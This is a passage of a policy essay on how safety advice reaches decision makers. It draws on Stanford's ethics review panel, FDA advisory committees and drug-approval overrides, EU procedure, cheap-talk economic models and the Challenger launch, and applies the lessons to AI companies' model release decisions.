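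Applicants write a short statement in two parts. The first describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second sets out principles for reducing those risks and shows how the project's design follows them. The second part was added later because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. After the grant programme picks the projects it wants to fund, at least two faculty members from different fields review each one and score their concern from one to five. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and decides which researchers must respond before it will recommend funding. The first round of comments is anonymous to protect relations between colleagues.

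In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Some of the resulting commitments were more substantial than others. A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether the work would cause teachers to lose their jobs. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. The team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in all its papers, and the panel accepted that. Such a promise may influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer who bought the technology from using it to spy on staff.

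Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent felt that it had influenced their project's design. The second figure is rough because so few responded, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers named a concrete change, and one of them had rebuilt the project around privacy. There was no comparison group, and some applicants had chosen the programme because of the review. The study is decent evidence that researchers will put up with such a process and that some will change their plans, but it did not test whether the review made society safer.

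Researchers cannot get the grant money without going through Stanford's review, but the grant programme makes the final decision and may fund a project that the panel advises against. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also gives advice that its superiors may reject, but the chief executive can decide without waiting for that advice. Under Stanford's design, the chief executive would have to wait for the advice but could still reject it, so a company that will not accept a veto has little reason to refuse the design. The design would also need a deadline for the reviewers.

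Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 grants of up to $75,000, still requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria.

AI conferences have attached ethics review to publication instead. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest, conditionally accepted several papers in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. The researchers have finished their work by then, and Bernstein and colleagues object that review at this stage comes too late to affect the choice of data or design. A review just before a model's release has the same problem, since the company has already paid for the training and announced a release date.

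Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme since 2013 that covers effects on communities and societies as well as on research participants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to something every team needs, such as permission to hire staff or take on interns. A frontier AI company would do better to tie it to computing time. If a team could not start a large training run until reviewers had finished with its plans, the reviewers would see the project while it was still easy to change. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before continuing such runs comes close to this.

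## Drug approval and advice superiors can override

At the FDA, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, almost every reviewer has a superior who can overrule them, whereas a university president cannot approve a study that the ethics board has refused. The agency also asks panels of outside experts to vote in public, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Reviewers and advisers still settle most cases, and when a superior approves a drug over their objections, the law requires much of the argument to be made public.

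### From filing to signature

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. The agency has 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it refuses to file the application, the process can end before anyone has judged whether the drug works, although the company may correct the application or insist on a review under protest.

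Once an application is filed, physicians judge the clinical trials, statisticians check the analysis, and other specialists examine dosing, toxicity and chemistry. A team leader combines their findings for the director of the division, a unit that handles one group of diseases. The division director signs most decisions, and an office director one level up signs those on wholly new drugs. Above them are the director of the drug or biologics centre and the commissioner, who seldom takes part in decisions about individual products.

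If the official who signs decides against approval, the company gets a complete response letter, which lists the application's specific deficiencies, according to FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. The centre director does not have to see the letter. The company can then resubmit the application, withdraw it or, for most drugs, ask for a hearing. If it does none of these within a year, the agency may treat that as a request to withdraw, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026).

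A company can also appeal to the next official up. In August 2019 Ellis Unger, an FDA office director, refused to approve golodirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because of the risk of infections and kidney damage. The manufacturer, Sarepta, appealed to Unger's superior, Peter Stein, who granted the appeal, and the FDA approved the drug that December.

Superiors can override a lower official's refusal to approve a drug. The law gives the power to approve drugs to the health secretary, who delegates it to the commissioner, who delegates it further. At each level, a superior can take a decision back. In 2011 the secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the commissioner, who wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription.

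Appeals also give senior officials a lopsided view of their staff's mistakes. A company has the money and the motive to contest a false rejection, but the patients a false approval might harm usually don't know that reviewers disagreed until the drug is on sale.

The FDA must publish its staff's reviews 30 days after it approves a new drug. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, searched these reviews for all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. They found disagreements among staff over 42 of the drugs, including 12 over whether to approve the drug. Those against approval were mostly medical reviewers, team leaders and statisticians, and none was an office director. In 11 of the 12 cases the FDA attached a condition, such as a further study or a special safety programme, so the objections may have shaped the terms of approval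 even though they did not prevent it.

### How often the agency follows its committees

An FDA advisory committee consists mainly of outside scientists and doctors, often with a patient or consumer representative. Its members hear from the company, FDA staff and the public, then vote on questions the agency has written. The division reviewing the product usually decides whether to call a meeting, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*.

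*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 meetings on drugs and devices from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against the committee in 22 percent of them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings on drugs alone from 2010 to 2021, of which 219 included votes on approving a new drug. The table separates favourable from unfavourable votes. The rates for the earlier study come from MedCity News (2019).

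| Votes | When measured | FDA followed a favourable vote | FDA followed an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: drugs and devices, including safety actions | Within a year | 77% | 81% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs | After a year | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, leaving out votes that a later vote replaced | By 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

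Zhang and colleagues found that three quarters of the FDA's departures from committee advice were stricter than the committee wanted, while Daval and colleagues found that most were more lenient. Much of the difference comes from how long each study followed the FDA's decisions. The FDA often holds back a drug that a committee likes until the company fixes a problem. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reported that the agency later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had not approved within a year of a favourable vote.

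The FDA can also seem to have followed a negative vote until it approves the drug later, when it seems to have overridden the vote. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. By then the company may have run another trial, so the 20 drugs approved after a negative vote can't all be counted as overrides. But the agency seldom asked the advisers to review the new evidence. For six drugs it did return to a committee that had voted no, and the second vote was favourable each time.

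When the FDA departed from advice on safety warnings, by contrast, it usually did less than the committee recommended. At 27 meetings in the earlier study, the committee voted on an action such as a stronger warning or a withdrawal. The FDA departed from the advice after 13 of them, and in 12 of those cases it failed to take the recommended action within a year. These 12 make up more than half of the 21 cases in which Zhang and colleagues classed the agency as more lenient than its advisers. Only eight of the 21 were approvals of new products.

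A year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85 percent of the new drugs that committees supported and 12 percent of those they opposed. This agreement does not prove that the committees influenced the FDA, which might have reached the same decisions alone. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agency organises meetings to favour the decision it already wants. The agency also chooses which drugs to bring to a committee. According to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

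### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows more.

In this model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects. The superior learns which projects are good with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the best project. Because some projects are terrible, an uninformed superior does better to accept the subordinate's recommendation than to choose blindly, provided that their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If a busy superior understands one file in ten and the subordinate understands eight in ten, the subordinate settles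 72 percent of the decisions, even though the superior has the right to make all of them.

A superior could reduce that share by studying more files, but the subordinate would then have less reason to work. Suppose the subordinate gains b from getting a preferred project through. Extra effort benefits the subordinate only when the superior remains uninformed, so the subordinate keeps working until the burden of a little more effort reaches (1 − E)b. If E rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward for effort falls from 0.9b to 0.5b, and the subordinate learns less. Reviewers whose director often steps in may investigate less thoroughly, which makes it harder for the director to avoid stepping in again.

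This explains the power of FDA staff well, because a centre director who oversees dozens of new drugs a year cannot repeat the statisticians' work on each. It explains the committees' power less well, because their members typically study a drug for days or weeks, using material that the company and FDA staff have prepared, while the staff have had the full file for months.

Committees bring clinical experience, but it probably matters at least as much that they give their advice in public. Once ten specialists have said publicly that a drug does not work, a director who approves it has to explain why they were wrong. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some of the staff's advantage in knowledge, but its advice is not public.

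A superior may also know something the advisers do not. In 2019 a committee voted 8–5 in favour of delaying approval of selinexor, a blood cancer drug, until a larger trial had finished. MedCity News reported that the FDA approved it anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial. The trial's final results were favourable, and the agency widened the approval in 2020.

### Eteplirsen

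Sarepta submitted eteplirsen, another of its drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to the FDA with very little evidence. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Eteplirsen was meant to restore some dystrophin in about 13 percent of patients. Sarepta's main study had 12 boys. After about three and a half years of treatment, their average dystrophin level was 0.93 percent of normal. The company argued that they walked better than similar boys in older patient records.

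FDA reviewers doubted the comparison, because the distance a boy walks in six minutes depends partly on effort and encouragement. They also doubted that so little dystrophin could help. In April 2016 the advisory committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the company had not shown the drug worked. It also voted 7–6 against the case for *accelerated approval*, which is easier to make. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a protein level, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit.

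Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, decided to grant accelerated approval. She had asked for more biopsies, which showed that the average dystrophin level in 12 further patients rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal in 48 weeks. Woodcock argued in a memo that even small increases might help, that the drug had shown few serious side effects, and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease with no good treatment.

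Unger, the responsible office director here too, appealed the decision and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". He also wrote in the appeal that Woodcock had said Sarepta needed capital. An internal board examined the dispute. Its chair sided with the scientific critics and objected that Woodcock had settled on approval before the reviewers finished their work. The commissioner, Robert Califf, had formal authority to reverse the decision but deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

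Later evidence has given little support to Woodcock's decision. The European Medicines Agency recommended refusing eteplirsen in 2018, and Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline for its confirmatory trial. In November 2025 the company reported that a placebo-controlled trial of golodirsen and another closely related drug, both approved on dystrophin levels, had missed its main goal. This result is evidence against the reasoning behind eteplirsen's approval, although the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

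Outsiders can judge the override because the FDA published the measurements, Woodcock's memo, Unger's appeal and Califf's decision. A reader who thinks that 0.44 percent of normal dystrophin could matter can side with Woodcock and say exactly where they think Unger went wrong.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab was Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. A later analysis with more data found that in one trial the high dose slowed decline by 22 percent, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. About a third of the high-dose patients developed brain swelling.

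This time the reviewers were split. The office responsible for neurology drugs favoured the application and presented it to the advisory committee in a document written jointly with Biogen. The FDA's statisticians argued that the failed trial undermined the successful one. In November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 members voted against accepting the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

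In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had succeeded Woodcock as centre director, supported the decision in a memo arguing that the removal of amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The committee had never voted on that argument, and an FDA official had told its members that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. The agency could therefore say that it had approved the drug on different grounds and had not contradicted the vote. That defence is procedurally correct but weak, because the FDA could have called the committee back. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* recounts that three committee members resigned.

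A congressional investigation reported in December 2022 that the review had been full of irregularities. Investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over one year, and found that the agency had not documented some of their contacts. The published file had therefore shown the statisticians' dissent but not how closely their colleagues had worked with the company.

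Other institutions acted on the disagreement long before Congress did. Several large hospitals refused to give patients the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. Joseph Ross, a co-author of the 2019 study, had told MedCity News two years earlier that evidence too weak to convince a committee might not convince insurers either. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024, before the confirmatory trial had finished, citing commercial priorities.

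The scientific argument for the override has held up better than the procedure. Two later antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, so Cavazzoni's premise was at least plausible. Nobody knows whether aducanumab would have shown a similar benefit in such a trial.

### Elevidys and the staff below the director

A centre director can overrule the centre's own reviewers, as Peter Marks of the biologics centre did twice with Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In May 2023 an outside committee voted 8–6 for accelerated approval, and Marks then approved the therapy for boys aged four and five against the reviewers' advice. A larger trial missed its main goal that autumn, but in June 2024 Marks extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, overruling the review teams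 and two senior officials. He relied on secondary results such as how fast boys got up from the floor.

In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's therapy. Sarepta paused shipments for patients who could not walk, and in November the FDA withdrew its approval for those patients and added its strongest type of warning, for liver damage. The deaths strengthen the case for requiring proof of benefit, but they do not show that the FDA's staff foresaw this harm, because the staff's main objection had been that the therapy was not proven to work.

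### Europe divides advice from decision

In the European Union, an expert committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug and gives an opinion. Each member state nominates a member to the committee. The European Commission then issues the legally binding decision. The Commission has formal authority but no large scientific staff to repeat the assessment, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms its E is close to zero, and it almost always follows the committee's opinion.

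In July 2024 the European committee recommended refusing lecanemab, the Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had fully approved a year earlier after a unanimous vote by its own advisory committee. In the main trial the drug had reduced decline by 0.45 points on the same 18-point scale, and the European experts thought this did not justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

The company asked for a re-examination, which European law assigns to different lead assessors. That November the committee recommended approval for a smaller group that excluded people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling. In the remaining group, 8.9 percent of those on the drug had swelling, compared with 12.6 percent of all treated patients.

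Before approving the drug, the Commission asked the committee in January 2025 to consider new safety information and whether the proposed precautions were clear enough. The committee kept its opinion, and the Commission authorised the drug in April. The Commission had used its authority to send the matter back without substituting its own scientific judgment for the committee's.

Under European rules, if the committee cannot reach consensus, dissenting members give their reasons, which the agency publishes with its assessment. If the Commission proposes to depart from an opinion, it must explain the differences in detail. The agency also publishes assessments of drugs it has refused, so outsiders can look for false rejections as well as false approvals.

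### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

After Marty Makary became commissioner in 2025, the FDA nearly dropped expert committee votes on individual drugs. Makary had earlier called it "a slap in the face to science" for the agency to bypass an expert panel, according to POZ, a health magazine. George Tidmarsh, then the head of the drug centre, said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He wanted committees to study broader questions instead, such as which outcomes trials in a disease should measure. That is a sensible use of experts, but it would not give anyone outside the agency a chance to object to a particular approval.

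The FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes on drugs in 2025, according to a count by the bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. From 2020 to 2024, it had gone against 16 percent of votes. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the 2025 count is suggestive but not firm evidence of a change.

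No committee then met on a drug application until 30 April 2026. In BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, the consultant Steven Grossman criticised the agency's "fiat decision-making". In July a committee considered two treatments that the FDA had already rejected. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that it voted 9–3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and 10–3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment.

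The FDA had refused RP1 twice, and its reviewers still had concerns at the meeting. The FDA granted accelerated approval one week after the vote, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot*. The maker of deramiocel responded to its defeat by narrowing the use it wanted approved, and the FDA moved its decision deadline from August to 22 November.

Committees can also be more lenient than the evidence warrants. The same month, another panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, short protein fragments that some clinics sell as treatments, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

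Meanwhile, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters. It released a first batch of more than 200 in July 2025 and promised in September to release new ones promptly. Companies had often left out some of the FDA's reasons when describing their rejections. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, FDA researchers had compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons in them.

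In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned against the FDA's policy of publishing complete response letters. The company called publication unlawful and asked for ten days to object before any release, BioSpace reported. The FDA paused the releases that month, then published 14 more letters in July. By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

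Even a steady supply of letters would not replace committees. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a consumer newsletter, points out that the letters present the FDA's thinking, while a committee adds outside views. A letter also gives the position of the whole agency, so it may not reveal whether the staff wanted to approve the drug.

Liu also reported that the agency had quietly shelved Makary's priority voucher programme. The programme had promised selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, with senior officials from across the agency meeting to consider the file. Faster decisions can help patients, but the process also shifts real authority upwards, because reviewers with less time learn less and senior officials who attend the deciding meeting have less reason to defer to them.

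Makary said in an FDA broadcast that the primary review team had made every decision to approve or reject a drug. A possible counterexample came in May 2025, when Vinay Prasad, the new director of the biologics centre, limited two Covid vaccines to older people and those at higher risk, although agency scientists had supported wider use. Makary's defenders could reply that Prasad changed who could get the vaccines, not whether the FDA approved them. The FDA published Prasad's memos, so outsiders could see the disagreement and the reasons.

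Less is public about the first rejection of deramiocel, in July 2025. BioSpace's *Capricor Shares Rise as FDA Sets August Decision Date* described the therapy as "potentially caught between" Prasad and Nicole Verdun, one of the officials Marks had overruled on Elevidys. Outsiders cannot check this because the FDA does not have to publish staff reviews of a drug it refuses.

Many of the people with formal authority have since left. By April 2026 the drug centre was on its fifth director in 16 months. Makary resigned as commissioner, the White House withdrew a nominee for the post, and on 30 November the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A new director knows few of the files and must either rely on the staff or overrule them with little information.

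### A public record for AI releases

OpenAI's announcements of GPT-6 Astra left out the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Under a duty like the FDA's, the company would have to publish, within 30 days of release, the group's recommendation, the reports behind it, any dissent and the chief executive's reasons. The duty could also follow the European rules by requiring minority opinions in the members' own words and a detailed explanation whenever the final decision maker departs from the advice.

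Such a record would let other people respond to an override, as hospitals and Medicare did with aducanumab. If a bank learned that safety staff had opposed a model's release, it could wait before giving the model access to customer accounts. Courts can use such a record too. In 2013 a federal judge compared Sebelius's decision on the emergency contraceptive with the FDA's own scientific findings and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. But the record would not stop an override. Marks overruled the staff on Elevidys twice, knowing that the FDA would publish their objections.

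AI companies have a stronger case for secrecy than drug companies in one respect, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. They could redact those details and still publish the recommendation, the vote and the general reason for overruling the recommendation. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb decided against publishing rejection letters because redacting them would take staff time. But an AI company makes far fewer major release decisions than the FDA.

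Publicity could also make reviewers less candid. MacGregor and colleagues could count only written disagreements, and a safety researcher who expects a memo to reach the newspapers may prefer to object verbally. Requiring every member of the group to record a vote would make it harder to stay silent, but members could still give dishonest reasons.

The record should include refusals, so that outsiders can see who stopped a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Otherwise, the public learns only what the company chooses to announce about a rejected model. When drug companies chose what to announce about their rejected drugs, they left out 86 percent of the reasons for rejection.

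## What is lost between the evidence and the final decision maker

A published dissent helps outsiders judge a release, but the person making the decision needs to hear it before deciding. Evidence can be lost before it reaches a chief executive because reviewers shorten it, a reviewer who wants a particular decision slants it, or the launch date leaves too little time to gather or read it. These problems need different remedies, since an honest reviewer can still write too short a summary, and a biased reviewer who is asked for more detail may only write a longer biased summary.

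### What a summary leaves out

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described *uncertainty absorption*, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. Suppose a tester finds that a model helped 11 of 40 volunteers through a difficult laboratory step, though some of the 11 had done similar work before. The tester's manager writes "moderate help to novices". The safety group writes "below the threshold", and the chief executive reads "cleared". Each person may have drawn a reasonable conclusion, but the chief executive doesn't learn of the doubt about the volunteers. March and Simon pointed out that the recipient can hardly check such a conclusion and mostly has to trust whoever drew it, which gives that person influence.

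Leaving out the risk figures can change the decision even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a company gets three kinds of release proposal equally often, with 1, 4 and 10 percent risks of a serious accident. The reviewer passes all three, but the chief executive tolerates at most 6 percent. If the chief executive hears only that a proposal passed, the best estimate of its risk is the average, 5 percent, so the chief executive approves everything. If the chief executive also saw each proposal's risk, they would reject the third kind, and the average risk of an approved release would fall to 2.5 percent.

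A stricter chief executive, who tolerated only a 4.5 percent risk, would make the opposite mistake and refuse every proposal marked "passed", including those with a 1 percent risk. A verdict reported without the level of risk can therefore cause false rejections as well as false approvals.

The reviewer could fix this without sending the whole file by adding a second label for proposals above 6 percent, but would have to know the chief executive's limit. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, includes no number, so a member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can't tell from it which results the chief executive would want to see.

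### How much a biased reviewer can credibly report

Reviewers may also have their own view of what the company should do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an informed adviser can tell a decision maker when the two want somewhat different things. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives the simplest version of the model.

Let t be the amount of public access to a model that the chief executive would grant if fully informed, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted access. The reviewer knows t. The chief executive knows only that all values are equally likely, hears the reviewer's message and chooses a level of access, y. The chief executive's loss is (y − t)² and the reviewer's is (y − t − b)², so the reviewer always wants b more access than t. Both of them know b, the reviewer's bias. Messages affect the losses only through the choice of y, and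 the chief executive cannot check them.

Complete honesty cannot last under these conditions. If the chief executive believed every report, a reviewer with a bias of 0.1 who knew that t was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the access they wanted. The chief executive would expect this and stop taking exact reports at face value.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the reviewer says only whether t is "low" or "high", with the division at 0.3. The chief executive chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A reviewer who knows that t is exactly 0.3 would like access of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If t is lower, the reviewer prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the reviewer never gains by lying. If the division were at 0.5, the chief executive would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a reviewer who knew that t was 0.45 would falsely report "high"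 to get 0.75.

In general, the cutoff between two messages must be at ½ − 2b. With more messages, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so k messages are possible only if b is less than 1/[2k(k − 1)]. The table gives the most informative outcome at several levels of bias. Its last column shows how much the advice reduces the chief executive's average loss, compared with no advice.

| Reviewer's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Points of division | Reduction in average loss |
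|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Any | 100% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None | 0% |

The ranges are unequal because a report is more precise when it goes against the reviewer's known preference. When a reviewer who is keen to launch says "low", the chief executive learns that t is below 0.3, while "high" means only that t is somewhere from 0.3 to 1. A reviewer who is too cautious by the same amount would divide the scale at 0.7. Their approval would be informative, but their warning could mean anything from "never release this" to "release it with a few restrictions". A safety group that always asks for more protection therefore has trouble conveying when it is unusually alarmed.

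Under Sobel and Crawford's result, the reviewer also has a reason to regret the bias. According to the lecture, both sides do better on average when more messages are possible, because the reviewer, too, wants decisions to follow the facts. Communication can still fail even when the bias is small. If the chief executive ignores all advice, the reviewer has no reason to make it informative, and the chief executive is right to ignore uninformative advice.

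The model fits a reviewer's overall judgment better than test results. A chief executive can have someone rerun a test, and a reviewer who invents a score may lose their job. Reviewers have more freedom when they say that a risk is "acceptable" or choose which results to put on the first page. If the report must include figures that someone else can check, the model no longer applies to that part of it.

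### When an intermediary helps

A message can lose even more when it passes through another person. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains in which everyone may want to influence the final decision. When nobody randomises their messages, an intermediary can never improve communication, a more biased one can only make it worse, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

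In this example, a product executive with a bias of 0.8 sits between the reviewer, whose bias is 0.1, and the chief executive. When the reviewer says "low", the product executive expects t to be about 0.15 and wants access of 0.95, so passes on "high". The chief executive knows this and learns nothing from either message. An intermediary can disagree with the chief executive more than the reviewer does without doing any harm, as long as the intermediary's bias is no more than 0.25. Such an intermediary would relay "low" faithfully, because they would find access of 0.15 at least as attractive as 0.65.

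Adding a second intermediary can prevent the loss of information. In the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011), the sender gives the same message to two intermediaries at once, both with a bias of 0.8. If their accounts differ, the decision maker assumes the worst and chooses 0. Neither intermediary wants that, so neither gains by lying alone. But both could gain by agreeing on the same lie, which is a serious problem if they are colleagues who want the same launch.

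The threat also depends on both intermediaries having the same information. Migrow (2018) points out in *Designing Communication Hierarchies* that when experts have separate, imperfect evidence, a manager cannot treat disagreement as proof of dishonesty. Two AI testing teams that run different tests will sometimes disagree honestly. A chief executive who punished them for it would teach them to agree on what to say before reporting.

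Intermediaries can help when direct communication is poor. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, showed that however much the expert's and the decision maker's interests differ, some intermediary with interests of their own would serve the decision maker as well as the best neutral one. Suppose a product team has a bias of 0.3, which is too large for the team to tell the chief executive anything credible directly. A slightly cautious safety group, with a bias of −0.1, reads the team's reports first.

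Under the formulas in the appendix, the team reports "low" if t is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. The safety group passes on every "low" report but changes 37.5 percent of the "high" reports to "low". The chief executive then chooses 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high". The team has less reason to exaggerate because the safety group may change a "high" report to "low", and because "low" no longer leads to a very restrictive decision.

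The safety group would not have to randomize deliberately if the product team were slightly unsure how cautious the group is. But this arrangement cuts the chief executive's average loss by only 12 percent, and it works only if the group's bias is between about −0.07 and −0.2, a range too narrow for a company to hire for. According to *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction*, a group biased in the same direction as the product team may also help, but only if the team could have communicated something directly to the chief executive.

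Pooling reports can also make people more honest. In one of Migrow's examples, two experts each have one piece of evidence, either favourable or unfavourable, and both want more than the manager does. If they report separately, both tell the truth only if their bias is at most 1/8. If one collects both pieces and tells the manager only whether at least one is favourable, they stay honest with a bias of up to 3/16, because a lie would now move the manager's decision further than they want.

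The drawback is that the manager cannot distinguish a mixed result from two good ones. That may be acceptable for a marketing budget, but a chief executive deciding whether to release a dangerous model needs to know about one alarming result among several reassuring ones. An AI company would do better to make test results checkable than to rely on such vagueness.

### Challenger

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in much colder weather than for any earlier shuttle launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the accident, traced how engineers' objections to the launch were passed up and where they stopped.

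NASA's launch approvals had four levels. Contractors certified their hardware to project managers at NASA's centres. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator who made the final decision.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spoke by telephone with project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued that cold would stiffen the rings and slow their sealing. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's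 advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. Its engineers repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. In the signed recommendation it faxed to NASA, Thiokol acknowledged that the rings would be colder than before but did not mention that its engineers still opposed the launch.

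Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. By his account, the Marshall managers told him that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich that night and discussed ice on the launch pad and rough seas in the booster recovery area, but they did not mention the O-rings. Reinartz later testified that he had considered the matter resolved at his level. The morning after the call, he told the director of Marshall about Thiokol's concern and how it had been settled, but the director did not take it further.

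Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the chair of the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Moore and Aldrich had also not known that Mulloy had recorded the seal problem as a formal constraint on launches in 1985 and then waived it before every flight.

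The objection thus went from "do not launch" to "resolved" in one evening, and then dropped out of the discussion. But the evidence was already incomplete before it reached NASA. During the conference, participants compared the temperatures only of flights on which the rings had been damaged. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so temperature seemed to matter little. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Even an executive who heard the whole discussion would have lacked the comparison that made the engineers' case.

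People disagree about how much blame the project managers deserve. The commission was troubled by Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had followed NASA's reporting rules and had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years. If Vaughan is right, more scrupulous managers would not have been enough. NASA would also have needed a rule requiring managers to tell Aldrich whenever a contractor's engineers objected, even if the contractor's managers had since withdrawn the objection.

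Such a report might still not have stopped the launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told Aldrich that morning that it could not assure NASA the ice on the pad was safe. Aldrich consulted others and went ahead. But Rockwell had stated its position ambiguously, and a manager would have found it harder to set aside Thiokol's first recommendation, which gave a temperature.

### A week to test GPT-4o

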